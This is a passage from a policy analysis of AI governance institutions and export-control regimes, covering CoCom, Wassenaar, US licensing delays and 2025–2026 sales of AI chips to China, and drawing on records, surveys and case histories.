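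Roberts and colleagues call the existing AI institutions a weak regime complex and want to strengthen it before creating any central institution. They want the institutions to align their goals, share information and find ways to settle conflicts, with the OECD supplying expert guidance, ideally under a mandate from the G20. They make a policy argument supported by examples, several of which show how weak the current system is. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools by 2023. At least four international bodies write technical standards for AI, which lets companies choose the one that suits them best. China is not a member of the Global Partnership on AI, and no Chinese companies belong to the industry-led Partnership on AI.

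The paper's model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments stopped relying on one central bargain and encouraged action at many levels. Roberts and colleagues admit that AI is more exposed to rivalry between states than climate policy is. They also reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. That reason applies to downloadable models but applies poorly to chips, because ASML has a monopoly in advanced lithography. It therefore does little to rule out a central body that covers only hardware, a possibility Cihon and colleagues had raised.

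The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency is a better reason for caution. Governments founded it in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, and by then they broadly agreed on the danger. Roberts and colleagues saw no such agreement on AI.

### Experimentation or duplication

If many institutions adapt better than one, their work should differ observably from mere duplication. Cihon and colleagues propose monitoring whether AI bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps, using surveys, network analysis and automated comparison of texts. Researchers could learn much from these measures about how institutions relate to each other, but a test of adaptability also needs evidence about behaviour, because two bodies could coordinate perfectly on a rule that nobody follows.

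| What to observe | Sign of useful experimentation | Sign of duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the rules | Bodies try different rules on similar problems | Bodies reissue the same principles |
| Measurement | Someone compares accidents, evasion or compliance | Bodies report meetings and documents |
| After a failure | Governments drop the rule and copy a better one | Every rule stays in place |
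| Choice of forum | Companies join bodies whose rules work | Companies choose the least demanding body |

The gene banks pass much of this test. They tried one arrangement, found it unworkable and replaced it, and governments wrote the replacement into a treaty. Election monitoring is a mixed case. Judith Kelley found that competing monitors brought more resources and that governments that might have refused a UN mission could invite another organization instead. But the monitors crowded into capital cities, where the press was, and some governments picked the observers they expected to be most lenient.

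AI institutions had shown few signs of experimentation when Roberts and colleagues wrote. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then endorsed a set drawn from them. The two bodies coordinated, but Roberts and colleagues consider such principles vague enough for governments with opposed policies to accept. A company that prefers one standards body to another might be choosing better engineering or weaker demands, and only data on what happens under each standard could show which.

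The same problem affects the fear that developers will move to lenient jurisdictions. To show that this happens, researchers would need records of where companies trained or released models before and after one country tightened its rules, and the same records for similar companies that the change did not affect. An office abroad would be weak evidence, since a company may open one for customers, staff or cheap electricity.

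Speed is easier to measure, as the time between recognising a problem and changing what people do. The existing cases don't clearly show that overlapping institutions are faster than centralised ones. The gene-bank dispute took about ten years and the refrigerant conflict took longer, but Kyoto's central credit scheme was also very hard to fix.

Autonomous weapons may be a better comparison. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Cihon and colleagues describe the talks as slow and report that frustrated campaigners threatened to take the issue elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban had done. If a smaller group of states wrote its own treaty, researchers could compare how soon each forum produced a text, which military powers accepted it, and whether any of them changed a weapon as a result.

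## Export control alliances since 1949

Western governments have coordinated their export controls since 1949, but their power to veto each other's decisions has changed. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) that year, and each member could block another's sale of a listed item to the communist bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, lets each government decide its own sales but still requires unanimity to change the list. Since 2022, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have written separate rules for chipmaking machines and tried to align them afterwards.

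### How CoCom decided a case

CoCom had no treaty, no enforcement power and very little publicity. Much of what is known about its routine comes from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A company that wanted to sell a listed computer to the Soviet Union first applied to its own government. If it backed the sale, that government asked CoCom for an exception, and delegates from the 15 members considered the request at a weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, so the default outcome was no sale.

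CoCom's procedure allowed 18 days for a decision, then an automatic two-week extension, then further weeks if the requesting government chose to wait. Some American officials did not know these deadlines existed. A presidential task force found that the CoCom stage added an average of 40 days to most American cases. Congressional auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members did.

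| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

The members refused 101 of these 5,322 requests, or 1.9 percent, but CoCom was stricter than this rate suggests. In 1976 they approved 84 percent of requests but only 36 percent of their total value, largely because applicants withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million. The figures also leave out sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

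Fifteen governments held a veto in CoCom, but the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that the committee refused in 1977. If every government had voted as it did but only the American vote had counted, at most one more sale would have gone ahead. In Tsebelis's terms, the strictest member absorbed the others. Some of them may have kept quiet because they expected the Americans to object, so it is impossible to tell from the record how strict they would have been alone.

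None of the 101 refusals went to an American exporter, although the United States submitted 2,241 of the requests. It had the longest national control list, so it may have filtered out weak requests before they reached Paris. Its allies may also have been reluctant to vote against it. Some of them suspected commercial motives, and one French complaint was that members blocked a rival's product until they could make it themselves. A US National Academies panel looked for evidence that Washington used the process to win business unfairly, and reported in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) that it had found none.

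### Exceptions from an ageing list

Changing CoCom's embargo list took much longer than deciding a case. Members reviewed the list every few years, and for the 1979 review they had to submit proposals at least four months in advance. By one estimate, the list had 86 items in 1949, 285 during the Korean War, 170 by August 1954 and 149 in 1976. In *Trade as a strategic weapon*, Mastanduno (1988) found evidence that the United States accepted the 1954 cuts in a tacit exchange for better enforcement.

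Members had to agree unanimously to remove an item as well as to add one, so a single government could keep a control in place after the technology had spread. Computing spread fast, and *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British government archives, quotes an industry complaint that the lists would catch up with integrated circuits only when the circuits were "as common as lamps". Members argued for ten years about which computers to deny the Soviet military. The National Academies panel warned that governments unable to remove a control they no longer believed in might enforce it loosely instead.

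Exceptions relieved some of this pressure. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation, and computers made up well over half of the 1977 figure. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, members agreed to stop allowing exceptions for the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s they had taken the less powerful computers off the list, which settled the computer dispute. Losing the exceptions may have pushed members to fix the rule, but it may also have helped that their ministers began meeting again in 1982, for the first time in 25 years.

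The United States could also use its veto over individual sales to influence the list. In 1970 it blocked the British company ICL from selling two computers to a Soviet physics institute, citing their American parts. Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed to President Nixon, who took two months to reply and then gave way. In return, Britain had to support tight controls on computers at the next list review.

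Members could also bypass the committee. By 1979, governments had openly overridden CoCom refusals about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept a difficult case out of the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. France went ahead with a computer project in Romania without CoCom's approval.

US aid helps explain why the allies accepted the system at first. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with the East was only $1.8 billion. But Mastanduno points out that the State Department opposed using coercion and generally prevailed. By 1955 the trade exceeded the aid, yet the members stayed. British officials wanted looser controls but feared that without CoCom their competitors would sell whatever they liked.

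### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In April 1981 Soviet agents bought four computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan for $17.4 million. Each could shape propellers 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter, and CoCom's rules covered machines of this kind. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, was told that the machines were a different model that the rules did not cover, meant for a civilian electricity project. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied numerical controls. Norway's trade ministry recorded these as spare parts for a civilian facility, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

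Neither government asked for an exception, so no other member had a chance to object. Members could use their vetoes in Paris only after the exporter's own government had recognised an item as controlled. CoCom's rules required every member to approve an exception, but only the exporter's government reviewed a disguised product.

That reviewer could have mixed motives. A year after the scandal broke, The Christian Science Monitor reported American complaints that MITI still dominated enforcement in Japan although its main job was to promote trade. Norway's government was in a similar position because it owned Kongsberg.

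Discovery was also slow. Norway admitted violations in early 1987, and Japan had done so by July, after what a CIA officer's memoir, *The Toshiba Case*, calls months of "foot-dragging". By then six years had passed since the sale. The United States imposed trade sanctions on the suppliers, and Norway and Japan tightened their controls. Galeev and Sastry note that other serious evasions drew no comparable response, so a company weighing the risks in 1981 had little reason to expect one.

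One scandal can't show how often such sales got through. The National Academies panel considered CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect." It thought CoCom was weakest at monitoring exports to third countries, from which buyers could send goods on to the Soviet bloc.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The United States agreed to relax CoCom's lists in 1990, and the committee closed in 1994. Its members had begun negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Arrangement included Russia, the main successor to the Soviet Union, which CoCom had worked against, and now has 42 members.

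Wassenaar's members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. But each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, so one government can approve a sale that another would refuse. Changing the lists requires unanimity, and the members hold one plenary meeting a year. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

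Unanimity has protected opposite policies in CoCom and Wassenaar. In CoCom it helped the United States keep old controls on computers. In Wassenaar all 42 members must agree to add a new technology to the list, so the rule helps a member that wants no new controls. In 1987 the National Academies panel recommended dropping unanimity for removing items but called it essential for adding them. That advice suited an alliance with a common adversary, but in Wassenaar it would have left Russia able to veto new controls.

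Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bromley and Maletta (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals to add items to its control list. They add that agreement was often slow even without a Russian veto. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, is the only one of the four main export control regimes without Russia. Comparing how quickly each regime has updated its lists since 2022 could help separate the effect of the veto from ordinary slowness.

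The other members cannot simply expel Russia. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and a decision to create one would need Russia's vote.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Starting in 2024, governments put the blocked items on their national lists instead. CSIS compiled the dates below and also lists broader updates in Spain, Australia and Finland.

| Date in 2024 | Country | What the new or expanded controls cover |
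|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors, additive manufacturing |
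| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

Going outside the consensus body allowed the willing governments to act, but they were still slow. France took 23 months after the invasion to issue its rules, and Norway took 31. The eight months between the two looks short next to Wassenaar's three years, but it leaves out the 23 months before France acted.

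The American rule gave partners a reason to adopt equivalent controls by creating a licence exception for exports to countries that had them. In 2024 the exception covered 24 technologies and 11 countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though not every country qualified for every technology. An American company can ship a covered item to a qualifying partner without a licence, and the United States relies on that partner to control what leaves its territory. This removes a review from trade between allies, but it also exposes them to the problem seen in the Toshiba case, because goods from any ally can reach restricted buyers through a partner with lax controls.

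The European Union has a version of this problem inside its own market. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that goods controlled by one member state could move freely to another and be exported from there. Business groups also complained about conflicting national rules, which are hardest on small companies.

No new regime had replaced Wassenaar by mid-2026. Bromley and Maletta found that proposals for one had made little progress and that Wassenaar still served a purpose. Members had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there before adopting controls at national and EU level. The rule veto stopped the common list from growing, but the technical work continued. American withdrawal could damage that work more than the veto did. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar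 meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments.

### Chipmaking machines

The Dutch government could block sales of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines on its own, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In 2018 it licensed ASML to ship one to a Chinese customer. The licence expired in 2019, and after American lobbying the government did not renew it. The Netherlands still prohibits EUV exports to China, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

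Several governments had to act to control other machines, because buyers could turn to suppliers in other countries. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Japan's controls on 23 categories of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring licences to export ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines on 1 September 2023, almost 11 months after the US restrictions.

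China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. The timing is some evidence that Chinese chipmakers bought what they could before the rules tightened, but ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders for less advanced production lines, which it could fill when other customers postponed theirs. The figures also include models that the Dutch rule did not cover.

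The gap in servicing has lasted much longer. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in the restricted Chinese factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even when their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine. These machines need regular maintenance, so governments could restrict equipment that China already owns by banning its servicing. More than three years after the American rule, the allies had not agreed to do this.

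Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 to make allies' controls on chip tool exports to China as strict as American ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). If allies did not adopt equivalent controls within 150 days, the United States would extend its own restrictions to their companies. Sponsors later scaled the bill back but kept a ban on sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. Dutch rules only partly restrict those machines. Up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

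In June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his government's objections to Washington (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November, the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It was also seeking support in Brussels to block the bill (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*). The dispute did not end all cooperation, as the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, the same year.

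The threat has a Cold War precedent. The Battle Act of 1951 let the United States cut off aid to allies that shipped restricted goods to communist countries, but presidents used exceptions to avoid the confrontation, and the United States never ended any country's aid on those grounds. The MATCH Act would rely on American technology inside foreign machines instead of on aid. It would also be more one-sided than CoCom, because the United States would gain a veto over Dutch sales without giving the Netherlands one over American sales.

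### Comparing the designs

Judged on the five measures, no arrangement does best throughout.

| Measure | CoCom | Wassenaar | Matching national controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | Number unknown; disguised goods escaped joint review | One member can approve what another would refuse | Likely wherever a supplier country has a weaker rule |
| False refusals | At most 1.9% of requests in 1974–77, plus sales never proposed | Depend on each government | Depend on each government |
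| Delay per sale | About 40 extra days for most American cases | No joint stage | Shorter between partners that qualify for the licence exception |
| Predictability | Poor, with secret decisions and few stated reasons | Public lists, but national decisions vary | Rules differ by country and can change quickly |
| Speed of updating | Reviews every few years; one dispute lasted ten | Up to three years, and Russia can block additions | 8 months for the 2024 rules and 11 for chip tools, but servicing remains unsettled |

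CoCom's joint veto protects most clearly against a member that openly wants to make a dangerous sale, but it slows decisions and relies on each government to identify controlled goods honestly. Matching national rules are easier to update but leave gaps while some countries wait. For AI hardware, this history supports a joint veto on individual sales only if members can revise the list of controlled goods without unanimity, which none of these arrangements has allowed.

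The evidence for that combination is thin. Governments formed CoCom when they shared an adversary and the United States had unusual economic power, so its results may reflect those conditions more than its voting rules. Wassenaar has nearly three times as many members and no common target. The chip-tool controls are recent, and China has far more ways to retaliate than the Soviet Union had.

It is also hard to tell how much the controls achieved. Soviet computing lagged throughout the CoCom period, but Galeev and Sastry describe archival records of ministries and factories competing for the same smuggled Western computers. At one point a truck plant, military producers, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all wanted the same IBM machine. Some of the lag may have come from how the Soviet state distributed the computers it obtained, rather than from export controls.

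## Licensing records and surveys of exporters

The United States sends export license applications to several departments for review, much as CoCom sent them to several governments, and it publishes some figures on the results. Exporters described their experience in two surveys in 2026. These sources provide much more evidence about how layered review burdens applicants than about what it prevents.

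### The 90-day procedure

*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton 1995), issued as Executive Order 12981, set out the licensing procedure, and the current regulations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* follow it closely. An exporter applies to the Bureau, which can decide the case itself or refer it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The departments review it at the same time, and any that recommends denial must give legal reasons. If they disagree, the case goes to successively higher committees.

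| Step | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Departmental review | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce Department civil servant | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote, at assistant-secretary level | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
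| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of department heads | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The President | 5 to appeal | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President. But time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions, checking the buyer or consulting other governments doesn't count toward the limit, so an application can lawfully take much longer. The order gives applicants no right to enforce the deadlines in court.

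### Who can stop a licence

None of the three reviewing departments has a true veto. If Defense recommends denial, the chair of the Operating Committee can usually approve the licence anyway. To block it, Defense must then win a majority on the next committee. Four departments vote there, and a tie leaves the chair's decision in place, so Defense needs two allies. Alone, it can delay the licence by up to 51 days. The procedure is therefore closer to majority voting than to review in series.

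Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, defends this balance in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. In 2021 Congress considered an amendment that, according to Kim, would have let any one agency's view dominate, but the amendment failed. Its backers believed the committee routinely ignored the Defense Department. Kim replies that the great majority of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations.

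Only BIS can issue a licence, so it can block an export by doing nothing. By contrast, if another department makes no recommendation within 30 days, it counts as having no objection, so a staff shortage at the Energy Department should not hold up a licence for long. BIS can also impose restrictions alone. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that a letter imposing a new licence requirement on a single company needs no formal sign-off from the other three departments.

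Open disagreement is rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* says that the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases that year, equal to 1.6 percent of the applications BIS processed, and that 45 went on to the next committee. Some of these disputes were not real disagreements. Officials in the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had at times recommended denial to get more information through the dispute process.

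According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open, and Energy Department officials do not always know that a report exists. Reviewers depend on one office for the facts about a buyer, so their four recommendations are less independent than they appear. BIS also rarely checks buyers before licensing. It completed 54 of these checks in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 1,786 checks after shipment.

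BIS also decides the final text of a licence. Defense officials identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Defense discovered the changes only when its staff looked up precedents for new applications.

### Processing times and caseload

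The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 export license applications in the 2023 fiscal year. It approved 85 percent, denied 2 percent and returned 13 percent without action, for example because information was missing. The average application took 38 days, including the other departments' reviews. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications, nearly 20 percent fewer than in fiscal 2023, and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

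Most of the rise from 38 days to 62 came before the Trump administration took office in January 2025, though critics usually blame that administration for it. The average for calendar 2024 was already 60 days. A growing workload may explain part of that earlier rise. GAO found that the number of applications processed rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the licensing side of BIS had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to about 174.

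The official average is also a poor measure of the slowest cases, because it covers only applications that BIS has processed. An application that has waited 18 months will not affect the average until BIS finishes with it, so a backlog can grow while the published figure barely changes.

Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation reprinted by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The Semiconductor Industry Association collected this figure from its members, and it covers older chips as well as advanced ones, so it isn't specific to AI chips. A person familiar with BIS replied that chip exports to allies need a licence only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, these were unusual cases that may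 have needed a longer review.

Bloomberg's sources also said BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024. The person familiar with BIS blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. If both percentages are right, and BIS kept up with new applications in 2024, it received roughly 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it processed.

### The two surveys

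For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, CSIS surveyed exporters through three technology industry associations between January and March 2026. It asked for one response per company, from the head of trade compliance or someone in a similar role, on licensing times, lost business, foreign competition and dealings with BIS. It received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the chip industry and 94 percent from companies with more than 500 employees.

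The US–China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a shorter survey in July that also had 31 respondents. Zheng reports the results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

| Subject | CSIS | Business Council |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | 56% report an average above 180 days; 22% report one within the 90-day limit | 66% have had licences pending for at least three months; 31% for one to two years |
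| Change over time | 78% say reviews became longer in the past year | 56% say comparable licences took one to three months before this administration |
| Lost business | 54% lost business or contracts | 73% lost sales to Chinese competitors |
| Foreign alternatives | 88% say foreign competitors make comparable products | 82% say non-US suppliers offer alternatives to items awaiting a licence |
| Conduct of BIS | 8% call it very responsive; 38% call it somewhat or very unresponsive | 30% say it largely or moderately follows its own procedures; 47% say so of other export control agencies |

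These companies have an interest in faster licensing, and those with bad experiences were more likely to respond, as CSIS acknowledges. CSIS also compares its results with the 38-day average for all applications, although China is a main market for 77 percent of its respondents. Applications for China were already slower in the 2022 fiscal year, when they averaged about 77 days, compared with 40 for all cases, according to testimony quoted by the South China Morning Post. In the CSIS survey, companies that export mainly to China reported a median of 210 days and the others reported 135, but there were only seven others.

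Some of the Business Council's percentages are based on very few answers. Its figures for foreign alternatives and lost sales are all multiples of one-eleventh, so they probably come from 11 companies. The 17-point gap between BIS and the other agencies represents about five companies at most. Even so, both surveys make it hard to believe that the official average describes the experience of large chip exporters.

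Exporters also complained that they could not find out the status of their applications. Several in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out, which small companies can less easily afford. Even before the slowdown, BIS told applicants the result but not the details of the departments' discussions. Kim compares predicting the departments' votes to reading tea leaves. Layered review is therefore hard for exporters to predict even when it is fast.

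### Why licensing slowed

The same four departments worked under essentially the same deadlines in 2023 and 2025, so the number of reviewing departments alone can't explain the slowdown. Staffing and political direction both changed between those years.

BIS stopped processing licences early in 2025 during a policy review, then resumed processing some in late February, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Bloomberg found evidence of a continuing pause in March. By August thousands of applications were stalled, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

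BIS as a whole lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, after 2024. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 people on the licensing and rulemaking side had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and that 10 of the 12 most senior posts there had changed hands. The person familiar with BIS said that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked. New money is going mostly to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), the agency's head asked Congress for 370 more enforcement positions and 38 on the licensing side, and described those 38 as technical support for enforcement.

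Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, raised these problems in a letter of 29 July 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asks how many people have left BIS, whether Kessler personally reviews applications, and whether the two dispute committees still meet regularly. Her figure of a 20 percent staff loss is for the whole Commerce Department, and the letter relies largely on official reports and press coverage, so it adds little independent evidence of the cause. The question about the committees matters because, if they stopped meeting, a single department's objection could block a licence indefinitely, making it a veto in practice.

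A shift in political direction can also change licensing results even when the number of reviewers stays the same. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications (about two-thirds) involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). With the same layers of review in place, BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in any country in the last nine months of 2025.

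The review process may also have gained a layer that the regulations do not mention. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and block nearly every licence, whereas earlier heads of BIS rarely got involved in individual cases. The person familiar with BIS agreed that the administration had tightened its control but denied that this had caused a backlog. BIS handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day, so one official spending five minutes on each would need ten hours a day.

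This is some evidence against adding a reviewer who has too little time, but weak evidence against having several departments review a licence. *Management Matters*, a 2026 CSIS column, similarly attributes the trouble to bad management that would defeat any export policy, strict or loose.

Layers could still make a shortage more damaging. Suppose an office can process 125 applications a day and receives 100. In the simplest queueing model, an application's average time there is proportional to 1/(125 − 100). Losing a tenth of the office's capacity halves the gap between capacity and demand, so the average time doubles. Losing a fifth closes the gap, and the queue grows without limit. If the office loses a fifth of its capacity but applications also fall by 15 percent, as they reportedly did in 2025, the average time rises by about two-thirds.

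In this model, a shortage at BIS adds the same delay whether three other departments review the application or none do. But each additional office that must act is another place where a shortage can occur. The 30-day rule protects applicants from slow reviewers at State, Defense and Energy, but they have no similar protection from delays at BIS.

Disputes also take up staff time, as GAO notes, so an understaffed BIS has fewer people to answer other departments' objections. The same office handles licences and writes the rules, so a staff shortage there can slow both. In the Marine Link article, Reuters' sources said BIS had left several drafted rules unpublished for months. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, since the administration was negotiating with China over trade.

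Better records could show where applications get stuck. According to Congress Docket, a House bill, H.R. 8289, would require quarterly figures on how many applications are on hold, how many are with another agency, and how many are awaiting a final signature. If most were waiting for a signature at BIS, the number of outside reviewers would matter little. If most were with other departments, the case against layered review would be stronger.

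### Delay as a purpose

Some defenders of the system see delay as part of its value. They argue that slower exports of sensitive goods keep China's military and industry further behind, according to an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus that rejects the argument. BIS makes a related argument when it says it has ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of applications. On this view, a company's complaint about a 200-day review may be a sign that officials are examining applications more carefully than before.

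The article replies that foreign suppliers fill the gap, so when a licence is delayed, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the technology. It cites the Business Council's 82 percent figure as a share of applications, but the figure is a share of companies, probably nine of only 11. The companies also judged for themselves whether the alternatives were comparable. A Chinese customer who waits a year for an American product presumably doesn't consider the local one as good.

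The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix are a better example. In 2025 the United States withdrew their standing permission to bring American chipmaking equipment into their factories in China, and they had to apply for annual licences instead. By August 2026 both were testing Chinese tools, according to a Japan Times report cited in the article. Neither had decided to use them widely, but customers may prepare to switch in this way well before suppliers lose any sales.

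The two positions are compatible if they apply to different goods. Delay can restrict a buyer who has no other source, especially when the product quickly becomes obsolete, but if the buyer can order an equivalent elsewhere, it mainly shifts the sale to another supplier. In either case, delay is a crude control because it holds up harmless shipments along with dangerous ones. If officials believe a shipment is dangerous, refusing the license stops it more reliably and gives the exporter a clear answer.

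The evidence on this question is lopsided because exporters can count lost contracts, but nobody surveys the weapons programmes that were denied parts. The Commerce Department's inspector general did find the approval process adequate for reducing the risk of wrongly approving exports that could help China's military, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That finding concerns procedure, and the same report found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases of technology to China.

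Licensing records also miss sales for which nobody applied. According to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 suggests that American companies had sold advanced chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries without licences, possibly for more than a year. BIS could estimate its false approvals by inspecting a random sample of licensed shipments after delivery. It could estimate false refusals by having a second team review a sample of denied applications without knowing the first decision.

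## AI chips for China in 2025 and 2026

A Chinese company that wants the computing power of Nvidia's H200 chips can buy them, or rent time on them in another country. Since the end of 2025, a purchase has needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments. Renting had no clear licensing rule until November 2026. Because the company can use either route, a strict review of purchases limits its computing power only if something limits rental too.

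### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025, after trade negotiations with Beijing, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review. Sales were subject to conditions on supply and testing and a 25 percent tariff. Exporters also had to show that the buyer had screening and compliance procedures, according to EconoTimes.

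Of these conditions, only the screening requirement deals directly with who will use the chips. The supply condition protects American customers. The tariff raises money, and collecting a quarter of a chip's import value gives the government a reason to approve the sale, much as Japan's trade ministry had a reason to help exporters in the Toshiba case.

The State Department reportedly held up early applications, but by May BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Many other exporters reported slower reviews at the time, so an application's political priority seems to have mattered more than how many departments reviewed it.

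### What Congress published

The US government normally keeps export licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information on applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 percent, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

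BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 74 percent, because some applications may still have been pending. Buyers who expect rationing also often ask for more than they need. The approvals that EconoTimes lists by buyer make up about two-thirds of the total.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
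| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

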